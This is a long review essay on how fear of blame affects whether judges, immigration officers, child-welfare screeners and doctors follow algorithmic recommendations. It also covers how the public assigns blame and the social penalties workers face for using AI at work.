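Surden's example involves a high score. Suppose the score is low and the system recommends release. If the judge follows the recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, the mistake is public. If the judge overrules it and keeps in jail a defendant who would have behaved well, nobody can find out. F is now large and O is close to zero, so a fearful judge has good reason to overrule the system. Because fear of blame favours jail in both cases, judges appear to obey the score when it is high and defy it when it is low.

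An official recommendation to release might still weaken that fear. Say a judge expects nine times as much blame for releasing a defendant who then offends as for jailing someone needlessly. The judge releases only defendants who seem at least 90 per cent likely not to offend. If the recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, that threshold falls to about 82 per cent, and the judge would now release a defendant who seems 85 per cent likely not to offend. Albright proposes a mechanism of this kind to explain what happened in Kentucky.

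### A natural experiment in Kentucky

Before June 2011, court officers in Kentucky scored defendants with a checklist, mostly about their criminal records. They phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and could mention whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge decided within minutes. A new state law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same.

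Courts usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one changed judges' behaviour, but in Kentucky the score came first. Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions made there from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which a law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest.

Her first comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, because the law gave judges no new advice about them. Before the law, judges released about 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly half.

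The second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the line for a recommendation of release. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 present almost the same risk, but after the law only the first came with the recommendation. Defendants just below the line were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Some of that gap had other causes, because the risk label also changes at the line from "moderate" to "high", and defendants above it more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the effect of the recommendation. Judges granted release without money bail to only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points, so the recommendation increased such releases by about 40 per cent in borderline cases.

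The law also made discussing the risk level compulsory rather than optional, so some judges may have been responding to a prediction they hadn't heard before, rather than to the recommendation. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After correcting for the remaining 20 per cent, she estimates the recommendation's effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent.

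That range is less precise than it looks. It leaves out sampling error, the 80 per cent figure comes from dividing one uncertain estimate by another, and the data cover less than three months before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation could not rule out that the recommendation had no effect.

In another check, which doesn't depend on the 80 per cent figure, Albright examined people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that such people are low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. It is therefore quite likely that the recommendation itself changed decisions.

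The averages imply that judges still demanded money, or refused release, in about half of the cases where the law recommended leniency. Judges could overrule the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone.

#### Was it blame?

Albright tests two theories. Under the first, a recommendation only conveys information about risk, so it should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. Under the second, it makes some mistakes less damaging to the judge, so leniency should have increased for low- and moderate-risk defendants, as it did. Her results count heavily against the first theory. But they do not establish that judges were avoiding blame, because she assumed in her model that judges worry only about their reputations, and she had no measure of what they feared.

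Several other motives would produce the same data. A judge might follow the recommendation out of respect for the law, since it came from the state legislature. The recommendation also made release the option that needed no explanation, which would appeal to a busy judge even if explaining another decision took only two words. Or judges may have been persuaded by the law, which was a response to a growing number of prisoners, that jailing people who pose little danger is wrong.

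Information could still have played some part. A judge who hears that a defendant is a "moderate" risk does not learn how many such defendants get into trouble, and might reasonably infer from the new law that the number was acceptably small. This explanation is less plausible for defendants with no risk factors, whom any judge would already have considered safe.

Albright's descriptions of the mechanism have varied. The March 2024 version reported a 50 per cent increase for borderline cases and attributed it to "reputational cover" (Albright, 2024). The 2025 version gives the smaller range and refers to reduced liability, while an undated abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions". This last description is the vaguest and fits the evidence best. It could cover blame, but also a judge's effort or guilty conscience.

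A larger effect on bail may not reduce the number of people in jail. An American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia (2018) found that reforms using risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright's finding can also be true, because Albright counted how often judges required money bail, and a defendant who could have paid it would have been released either way.

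#### When judges face an election

A better test of blame would keep the recommendation the same and change how closely people watch the decision-maker. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* roughly does this by studying judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

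The usefulness of the score and a judge's respect for the law should not depend on how close an election is, so this is stronger evidence for blame avoidance than the Kentucky study. Pretrial misconduct rates barely changed, which suggests that the additional detention did little for public safety.

Even so, the judges may have been trying to look tough, and might have done the same without a score. Detaining a high-risk defendant both follows the system and pleases voters who want severity. Cases where the system recommends release would separate the two motives. If judges also overrule those recommendations more often before an election, they are avoiding the visible mistake of releasing someone who then commits a crime, and the score is useful to them only when it supports detention.

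Judges seem to react to publicity in other ways too. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a press article on research by Esthappan, describes judges as keenly aware of how their decisions reflect on them. Some also used the scores to save time in hearings that often last less than five minutes, and many judged a score's legitimacy by their own moral views about particular charges. Fear of blame is probably one of several motives, even for a single judge.

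#### Is following the score a mistake?

In the model, a worker with a threshold of 0.2 sometimes follows advice that she rightly believes to be wrong. But people's confidence in their own judgement can be misplaced. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who overruled an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most did no better than if they had decided at random.

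When most judges overrule the system badly, making them more afraid to overrule it might improve their decisions, because they would make fewer bad changes. The same fear would also deter the minority who overrule it well. An employer who wants better decisions would therefore need to know which judges are good at overruling the system, and raising the penalty for everyone would not reveal that.

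### Officers who answer to a supervisor

Judges are unusually independent, but most people who use risk scores have a boss, who may have chosen the system. David Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines US Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers who decide whether to detain noncitizens. The agency changed its software so that it could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and no longer release. Officers became only slightly less likely to follow the recommendation, so detention became more common. Albright reports that release rates fell by half.

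Hausman suggests that the agency's hierarchy may have given the recommendations extra weight. An officer who releases someone against the software's recommendation has to answer to a supervisor, while one who follows it has done what the agency seems to want. But the officers could also have seen the change as a new policy and followed it without any particular fear of blame. Albright adds that the agency changed the risk predictions at the same time as the recommendations, so the study cannot separate their effects.

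#### Screening calls about children

Child-welfare hotline staff work in a hierarchy, and their cases can end in very public tragedies. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible abuse or neglect decide whether to "screen in" a report (send it for investigation). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score for how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years.

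Disagreeing with a high score takes more work than agreeing with it. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the worker tells a supervisor whether they agree with the score. If the score is above a threshold, the report must go to investigation unless the supervisor completes a separate override process. The county's Department of Human Services, in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), more mildly calls this a default that supervisors may override "and do so regularly". The software preselects the opposite default, no investigation, when the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven.

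Supervisors who fear blame would probably need much more confidence to close a high-scoring case than to open a low-scoring one. If a supervisor overrides a high score and a child is later badly hurt, the record will show that a named person dismissed the tool's warning. If a supervisor overrides a low score and sends an investigator to a harmless family, the investigation will distress the family, but few outsiders will hear of it.

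The workers also had reasons to distrust the tool. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) examined how call screeners in the county used it. According to a summary of the findings in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the screeners received very little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways. They made a game of learning more about it together.

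This ignorance could affect their decisions in two opposing ways. A screener who thinks the tool is unreliable will assign a low p to its scores, which favours overruling them. But because she doesn't know what went into a score, she will find it hard to tell a supervisor what the tool got wrong. "I don't trust it" is a weak defence if a child comes to harm, so O may rise as p falls.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also describes earlier research in which the tool's predictions would have led to racially biased decisions, but workers reduced the bias by overruling erroneous scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) says the county's guidelines strongly encourage investigating the highest-scoring cases, which makes the overrides more notable.

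Frequent overrides do not rule out fear of blame, however. Supervisors may override only when they are almost certain that a score is wrong, and wrong scores may be common. They may also find it easier to overrule the tool when a screener agrees with them, since two people can then share the blame. To find out, the county could ask screeners and supervisors, before each decision, how likely they think the score is to be right. If they close high-scoring cases only when they are nearly certain the score is wrong, but open low-scoring ones on a slight doubt, the difference could reflect fear for their jobs or concern for the children.

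## Whom do observers blame when a person and a system err together?

People who want to avoid blame have to guess how others will assign it, and they can guess wrong. A judge who follows a risk score to protect herself gains nothing if the public blames her just as much for the result. A doctor who ignores an AI system because he thinks jurors distrust computers may be increasing his risk of being found liable. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) argues that expected liability is likely to affect whether doctors follow AI advice and what hospitals and developers do.

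Researchers can check these guesses by describing a mistake to members of the public and asking whom they blame. The researchers usually keep the harm the same in every version and change what the system recommended or how the person responded.

### A judge who releases a drunk driver

Surden predicted that a score protects a judge from blame when she follows it and exposes her to blame when she doesn't. Ozer and colleagues tested both parts of this prediction with two samples of American adults, one of 923 people and one of 1,842. Respondents read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk.

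In one version the judge decides alone. In the others the judge gets advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice is either probation or prison, but the judge grants probation in all seven versions, with the same result. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

Respondents blamed a judge who had agreed with the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the whole scale (roughly 0.8 of a point). For a judge who had disagreed with it, the difference was about 6 per cent of the scale (roughly 0.5 of a point). Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm, and neither changed whether respondents would vote for the judge.

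Ozer and colleagues then ran a second study with 1,423 people, using only the versions with no advice and with the algorithm. Blame again rose slightly with the algorithm, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with it, but the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little or no difference to how much the average respondent blamed the judge. That average may not be representative, because 60 per cent of the people who began the second study failed its attention check and were excluded from the analysis.

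How much respondents blamed the judge varied with their trust in experts in general. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those with the least. When the judge accepted it, they blamed the judge about 17 per cent less, though this difference could be due to chance. Only the most trusting respondents, a minority, blamed a judge who rejected the advice more than a judge who received no advice. Surden's prediction may therefore hold for a judge whose critics are mostly lawyers and academics, but not for one who worries about voters.

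The second study also asked whether the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement. Respondents were more likely to think so when the judge had agreed with the algorithm, and those who thought so assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this sense of abdication accounts for about 66 per cent of the effect that agreeing had on blame. But the total effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and the part explained by abdication was only 1.7 per cent of the scale, or about 0.15 of a point. The researchers warn that the result is not very robust. Abdication is a reasonable hypothesis about why following advice fails to protect people from blame, but the evidence for it so far is slight.

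These findings count against the idea that Kentucky's judges became more lenient because a recommendation protected them from blame. If it did, respondents should have blamed the judge less when the algorithm had recommended probation. Judges could still have expected that protection, or had other audiences in mind. Survey respondents read a short neutral description, whereas a real judge might face a rival candidate who repeats the defendant's risk score in campaign speeches. The experiment also covers only mistaken releases, so it can't show how people would view a judge who kept a harmless defendant in jail on an algorithm's advice.

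### Doctors who accept or reject a dose

Blame can have legal consequences in American medicine, where a jury may decide whether a doctor is liable for harming a patient. Jurors typically consider what a normal or reasonable doctor would have done, which has traditionally meant following standard care. Some legal scholars therefore warned that doctors would be more likely to be held liable if they followed unusual advice from an AI system.

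Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested that warning with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system that the hospital routinely uses recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. The 1,356 Americans who passed the comprehension checks rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

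In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans. They also recruited 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received and whether the AI had recommended it.

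| Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI recommended | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI recommended | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

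In 2020, following the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. Respondents therefore gave the AI's recommendation nearly twice the weight of medical custom. Doctors can't protect themselves by rejecting a nonstandard recommendation, because they lose more by departing from the AI's recommendation (1.22 points) than they gain by returning to the standard dose (0.68).

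Tacconelli and colleagues found the same order of ratings among Americans in 2023 and call the result a replication. But the AI's support raised ratings by only 0.42 of a point, about a third of its earlier effect, and the standard dose raised them by 0.29. Americans' views of AI could have changed in the three years between the surveys, or the first sample could have been unusual; two surveys are not enough to determine which. Among the German public, the AI's support added 0.30 to the rating of a standard dose and just 0.07 to that of a nonstandard one. German doctors were the most lenient group and gave a colleague who had followed the AI about 6 out of 7 for either dose.

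The experiments can show that a doctor with an AI system is usually better off agreeing with it. Neither includes a doctor without one, so a hospital could not use them to decide whether its doctors would be safer without such a system. A rating of reasonableness also differs from a verdict, which real jurors would reach after hearing experts from both sides and discussing the case among themselves.

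### Radiologists who miss what a computer found

An experiment led by Michael Bernstein comes closer to a verdict and does include a doctor working without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. One case involved bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Participants were given randomly assigned information about AI and then decided whether the radiologist was liable. In the brain-bleed case, they sided with the patient as follows.

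| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its rate of such misses stated | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. A computer that also missed the bleed helped the radiologist's defence a little at most, since a difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance in groups of at most 260 people. The defence was clearly weaker when the computer found the bleed.

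Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they were told how often the AI errs. Bernstein suggests that many people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and that learning about its errors makes them kinder to a radiologist who contradicts it. This makes sense if the AI found the bleed and the radiologist didn't, but it is harder to apply where both missed it. If participants believed the AI was infallible, the fact that it also missed the bleed would be an excellent excuse for the radiologist, and learning that it errs should weaken that excuse. Instead, support for the patient fell from 50 to about 33 per cent. Perhaps the error rate reminded participants that some bleeds are hard to see. If the stated rate was low, they may have inferred that most people would miss a bleed that such a good system had missed.

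A later experiment by some of the same researchers changed how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, which appeared with the study in March 2026, reports that the way a doctor fits AI into the work affects how liable people think the doctor is. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that about 75 per cent of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, while 53 per cent faulted one who had read it both before and after seeing that result. Both radiologists reached the same wrong answer, but the second had plainly formed an independent opinion. The respondents who accused a judge of abdicating seem to have wanted the judge to do the same.

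### Why would a jury be harsher than the public?

The results of the judicial and medical experiments are more similar than they first appear. A system's support did not protect the judge from blame, and it protected the radiologist little if at all. The results differ for rejecting a system that turned out to be right, which greatly increased blame for the radiologist but barely did so for the judge.

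The doctors in the dosage experiments fall somewhere in between. In 2020, ratings of doctors who agreed with the AI and doctors who went against it differed by about 20 per cent of the scale, but by 2023 the difference had shrunk to 7 per cent among Americans. For the judge, the difference was about 3 per cent, in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the researchers asked about blame in one case and reasonableness in the other.

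One likely reason is that a bleed already exists when the radiologist looks at the scan. If a computer can find it on the same scan, a juror has good evidence that a careful person could have found it too. A risk score doesn't prove anything similar about a crime that has yet to happen, and a defendant with a high score might have behaved well.

People may also expect different things from judges and radiologists. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Bertsou that the public wants experts to help decide how to carry out policies, but wants someone else to choose them. Whether to release a drunk driver depends partly on how much danger a community should accept, and people may think an elected or appointed judge should decide that personally. Whether a patient has bleeding in the brain is a factual question, and few people would want a radiologist's values to determine the answer.

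The questions differed as well. Mock jurors had to compare the doctor's conduct with a professional standard, and the AI's opinion is relevant evidence about that standard. Participants who read about the judge only had to say how much they blamed the judge. Someone who has just read about a dead pedestrian may answer mainly out of anger at the release and think little about who advised it. Asking participants the same questions about both a judge and a radiologist would help separate these explanations.

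### Blaming someone who was right to trust the system

Following a system can be the best policy and still lead to mistakes. If an alarm is right 95 per cent of the time and an operator working alone would be right 70 per cent of the time, the operator should usually defer to the alarm, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. Anyone judging such a mistake needs some idea of how much the operator could have contributed to the decision.

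Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, offer a way to calculate this. They call it causal responsibility, which differs from having a duty. It is the share of a person's actions that the system's output does not already determine:

causal share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

X is what the person does, and Y is what the system indicates. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so H(X) is how uncertain an outsider is about the person's next action, and H(X | Y) is how uncertain the outsider remains after seeing the system's output. A worker who always obeys an alarm has a share of 0, because the alarm predicts every action, and one who ignores it completely has a share of 1. In an invented case between these, a factory alarm goes off for half of all items, and a worker discards 90 per cent of the items it flags and 10 per cent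 of the others. H(X) is then 1, H(X | Y) is about 0.47, and the worker's share is 47 per cent.

Their experiment used 60 engineering students in pairs. One student, the actor, had to spot defective factory items by judging the height of rectangles on a screen, with a red or green light as an aid. The other sat behind and watched. Each pair worked with two aids, one no better than the actor at telling good items from bad, and one much better. The better aid caught 87 per cent of defects and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of good items. If actors had used the aids ideally, their causal share would have been 69 per cent with the weaker aid and 12 per cent with the better one.

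The actors behaved much as the model predicted, and both students in a pair generally recognized which aid was better and how much the actor was contributing. But when outcomes were bad, actors tended to blame the aid more than their own limitations, while observers judged the actor without taking enough account of what the aid could do. Douer and Meyer conclude that observers such as managers may hold users responsible for bad results even when those users were right to trust the system. In earlier research, they found that managers assigned control-room operators more responsibility for failures than the same model justified.

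Psychologists have long known of a similar habit, the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. A manager watching an operator sees the person press a button but is much less likely to notice the quality of the information on the screen.

Whether the observers were wrong depends partly on how well the formula reflects what a person deserves. It measures how unpredictable a person's actions are once the system's output is known, which isn't always a good guide. A worker who tosses a coin over every item has a share of 100 per cent, while one who studies each item carefully and agrees with the alarm every time has a share of 0, the same as a worker who is asleep. A manager could reasonably fault the sleeping worker for inattention, which the formula doesn't measure. The formula also describes performance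 over many decisions, so it can't be used to determine who caused a particular failure.

It is more useful as a warning about outcome accountability. A manager who sees only the final error may demand that operators overrule the system more often, which would make results worse with the better aid.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

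A good test of this argument needs a person with little control, but the judges and doctors in the experiments above were free to reject the advice and had the final say, so blaming them may be fair. The results do show that people readily blame a human who had a machine's support. Elish would expect this, but so would almost anyone who believes that judges should make their own decisions.

Automated cars provide a better test. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible the driver, the automated vehicle and its manufacturer each were for an accident, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated how aware the driver would have been of the situation and whether the driver could have taken control. According to the study's full title, people blame drivers for crashes that the drivers cannot reasonably avoid, which is very close to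 Elish's claim.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* examined blame for people who had no control over the vehicle they were in. Its seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants held the people in the driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger.

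Unlike an ordinary taxi, a driverless one has no driver to blame. People may want to blame a human and settle for whoever is available. This explanation agrees with Elish, except that the person doesn't seem to need to be nearby, since the result held whether or not the occupant was in the car at the time. Some participants may also have thought that using a driverless car is a risky choice that the user should answer for.

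Other evidence suggests that people do not generally tend to blame the human more than the machine. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine both acted autonomously. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

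The crumple zone may therefore depend on uncertainty about who made the error. People blame the machine when they can see that it broke a rule and the human didn't. If they can't tell who went wrong, they may rely on assumptions about who was in charge.

#### When an audit blames the whole team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 1,801 people. In each scenario, a bank employee processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An investigation found the team responsible for an error but did not establish which member had made it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility, meaning fault, between the two. Some imagined that they were the employee, and others judged somebody else. The table gives the employee's average share out of 100.

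| Who was judged, and for what | Paired with AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself, discriminatory lending (first study) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Another person, falsified client finances | about 65 | 51.4 |
| Another person, wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Oneself, loans that clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Another person, discriminatory lending (fourth study) | 64.1 | 55.1 |
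| Oneself, discriminatory lending (fourth study) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every row, the employee received a larger share of the blame when the partner was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points. Whether the error was serious or clerical made little difference. People also accepted more fault themselves when they had an AI partner, though they might have been expected to blame the machine. In the first study, participants with an AI partner still put slightly more than half of the fault on the AI.

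Averages hide how much observers disagreed. When both members of the team were human, most observers split the blame fairly evenly, which is the obvious answer if nothing is known about either person. When one partner was an AI, the answers in the second study varied much more. Some people evidently thought that a machine can't be at fault, while others were inclined to blame it.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, the belief that the human was freer than the AI to act independently. In the second study, this belief statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning fault, so some may have justified that judgment by describing the employee as free to choose. Neither how much of a mind participants thought the AI had nor feeling that AI threatened their own worth explained the effect.

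The fourth study also compared people's judgements of themselves with their judgements of an employee called Jo. With an AI partner, Jo received 64.1 and participants gave themselves 55.6. This resembles the difference between actors and observers in Douer and Meyer's experiment, but AI did not cause it, because the difference was just as large with a human colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, and all four studies concern imaginary bank loans. Still, the effect appeared in every study, and it supports the part of Elish's argument that a person can attract more blame for the same actions just by having a machine as a partner.

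The slider can't test the rest of her argument, that blaming the operator protects the organization, because it included only the AI and the employee. Any fault that participants took from the AI had to go to the employee. Ozer and colleagues used a separate scale for each party and found that blaming the algorithm did not reduce the blame on the judge. In the benefits office, a choice between the officer and the program would leave out everyone who built, bought or configured the program.

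## What social penalties do people face at work for using or refusing AI?

A benefits officer who has a chatbot draft a decision letter can lose her colleagues' respect even if the letter has no mistakes and she broke no rules. If they learn how she wrote it, they may conclude that she is lazy, or that the office could manage without her. In an office where everyone else uses the chatbot, she may instead look old-fashioned for writing the letter herself.

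To study how people react to workers who use or refuse AI, researchers have measured opinions by asking participants to rate others, intentions by asking what they would do, and conduct by watching what they do. A bad opinion may not harm an employee unless somebody acts on it.

### How people judge AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. The researchers recorded their predictions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

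The researchers first asked 497 people to imagine doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool (one that can produce text, images or code) or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used.

Another 1,215 people then rated imaginary employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They considered the AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others. Across 384 versions of the descriptions, the employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. These opinions suggest that the expectations were justified.

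*Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a conference poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), proposes that people judge employees harshly for using AI because it makes good work harder to interpret. A clear report is normally evidence that its author is able and worked hard, but it is weaker evidence of both if a chatbot could have written it. Help from a colleague also makes a report harder to interpret, yet people judged employees who got such help less harshly than those who used AI, so something else about AI must bother them. Reif told Dolan that people may be making assumptions about how AI users spend the time they save.

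In the hiring experiment, 801 people performed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others, playing hiring managers, chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had performed. Managers who did not use AI themselves tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users.

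A candidate could therefore miss out on a job for using AI or for not using it, depending on who was hiring. The researchers did not assign managers to use or avoid AI, so using it may not be what made some of them favour candidates who did. Enthusiasm for technology could explain both the managers' own use and their preference, and managers may also just like candidates who resemble them.

The last experiment tested whether the task matters. Its 1,006 participants judged candidates for manual work, such as writing notes by hand, or digital work, such as sending personalized emails. Participants who did not use AI were more likely to think AI users were lazy, and they rated them as less suitable, especially for manual work. For digital work the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly more suitable. These ratings are again opinions, and they don't necessarily mean that AI users lose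 their reputation for laziness when the job is digital, since an employer might think a candidate is lazy and still want the skill.

All four experiments used online participants, and those who rated or hired people did not know the people they were judging. Reif points out that the experiments can't show what happens when someone with a long reputation for hard work starts using AI. The penalty is probably smaller among people who know each other, because colleagues of ten years have much better evidence of how hard someone works than which software they use.

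#### Identical work, different ratings

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower on average. Because the code was identical, worse work cannot explain this penalty, which was larger for women and older workers.

That last result conflicts with the experiment by Reif and colleagues in which age and gender made no difference. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, a 2026 commentary, argues that people tend to see AI use as normal in members of advantaged groups, but as a cover for incompetence in people already stereotyped as less able. If so, the penalty should vary with the stereotypes in each occupation, which might explain the conflict. Engineering may have strong stereotypes about women and older workers,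 whereas Reif and colleagues described employees in many jobs. The commentary does not test this, and both experiments measured only opinions.

### How clinicians rate a colleague who uses AI

Professional reputation matters especially in medicine, where patients often cannot judge a doctor's skill and rely on referrals from other clinicians. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, to read about a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. Depending on the version, the doctor used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for making the decision, or used it only to verify the decision.

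| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill, 1 to 7 | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence, 1 to 7 | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience, 1 to 5 | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The doctor who relied mainly on AI scored 2.14 points lower for clinical skill than the doctor who used no AI. That difference is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for this type of experiment. Using AI only for verification reduced the penalty by a little over half. Similarly, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read a scan before seeing the AI's result.

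The harsh rating for relying on AI may be partly reasonable. Yang and colleagues warn that a doctor who lets a chatbot lead might overlook other treatments, and a clinician could object to that without being prejudiced against AI. The penalty for verification is harder to defend. The doctor who used AI to verify a decision had also reached it independently and then made the extra effort to check it, yet was still rated nearly a full point lower.

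The clinicians rated the technology's usefulness for accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, just above the midpoint, and that of a version customized for their own institution at 4.96. They apparently saw some value in the tool even though they thought less of colleagues who used it.

The sample is a weakness because only about 7 per cent of the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list completed the survey, and they may have had stronger views on AI than the rest. Another 123 people started the survey but did not finish it. Another limitation is that respondents rated one imaginary doctor and did not have to decide whether to send that doctor a patient.

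Patients may react similarly, though less strongly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic. Even a doctor who used it only for administration scored 3.71 for competence, compared with 3.85 for one whose description did not mention AI. Willingness to make an appointment also fell, from 3.61 to 3.32 for administrative AI and to about 3.15 for diagnostic or therapeutic AI. This measures intentions, which are closer than the other ratings to something that could cost a doctor money.

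### Hiding AI use and admitting to it

Employees who expect such reactions have a reason to hide their AI use. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* presents this secrecy as one effect of the penalty. The claim is based on the experiment in which people imagined using an AI tool and said they would be less likely to mention it. This shows that people intend to hide AI use in an imaginary job, but not how many employees do so in real ones.

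The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies of how nearly 4,000 people in the United Kingdom judged others who handed tasks to AI. People who used AI to write a personal message still made a bad impression when they admitted it. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, explains that using AI for such social tasks suggests that a person cares less about the task and what it represents. Using AI for practical tasks, such as writing code or organizing schedules, attracted far less criticism.

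The engineers who reviewed code were nevertheless critical of a colleague who had used AI to write it. They were judging professional skill, while the British participants were mostly judging character, so specialists may think less of someone for a use of AI that the public would consider harmless. An employee might safely tell a friend that AI wrote her code but prefer not to tell the engineer who reviews it.

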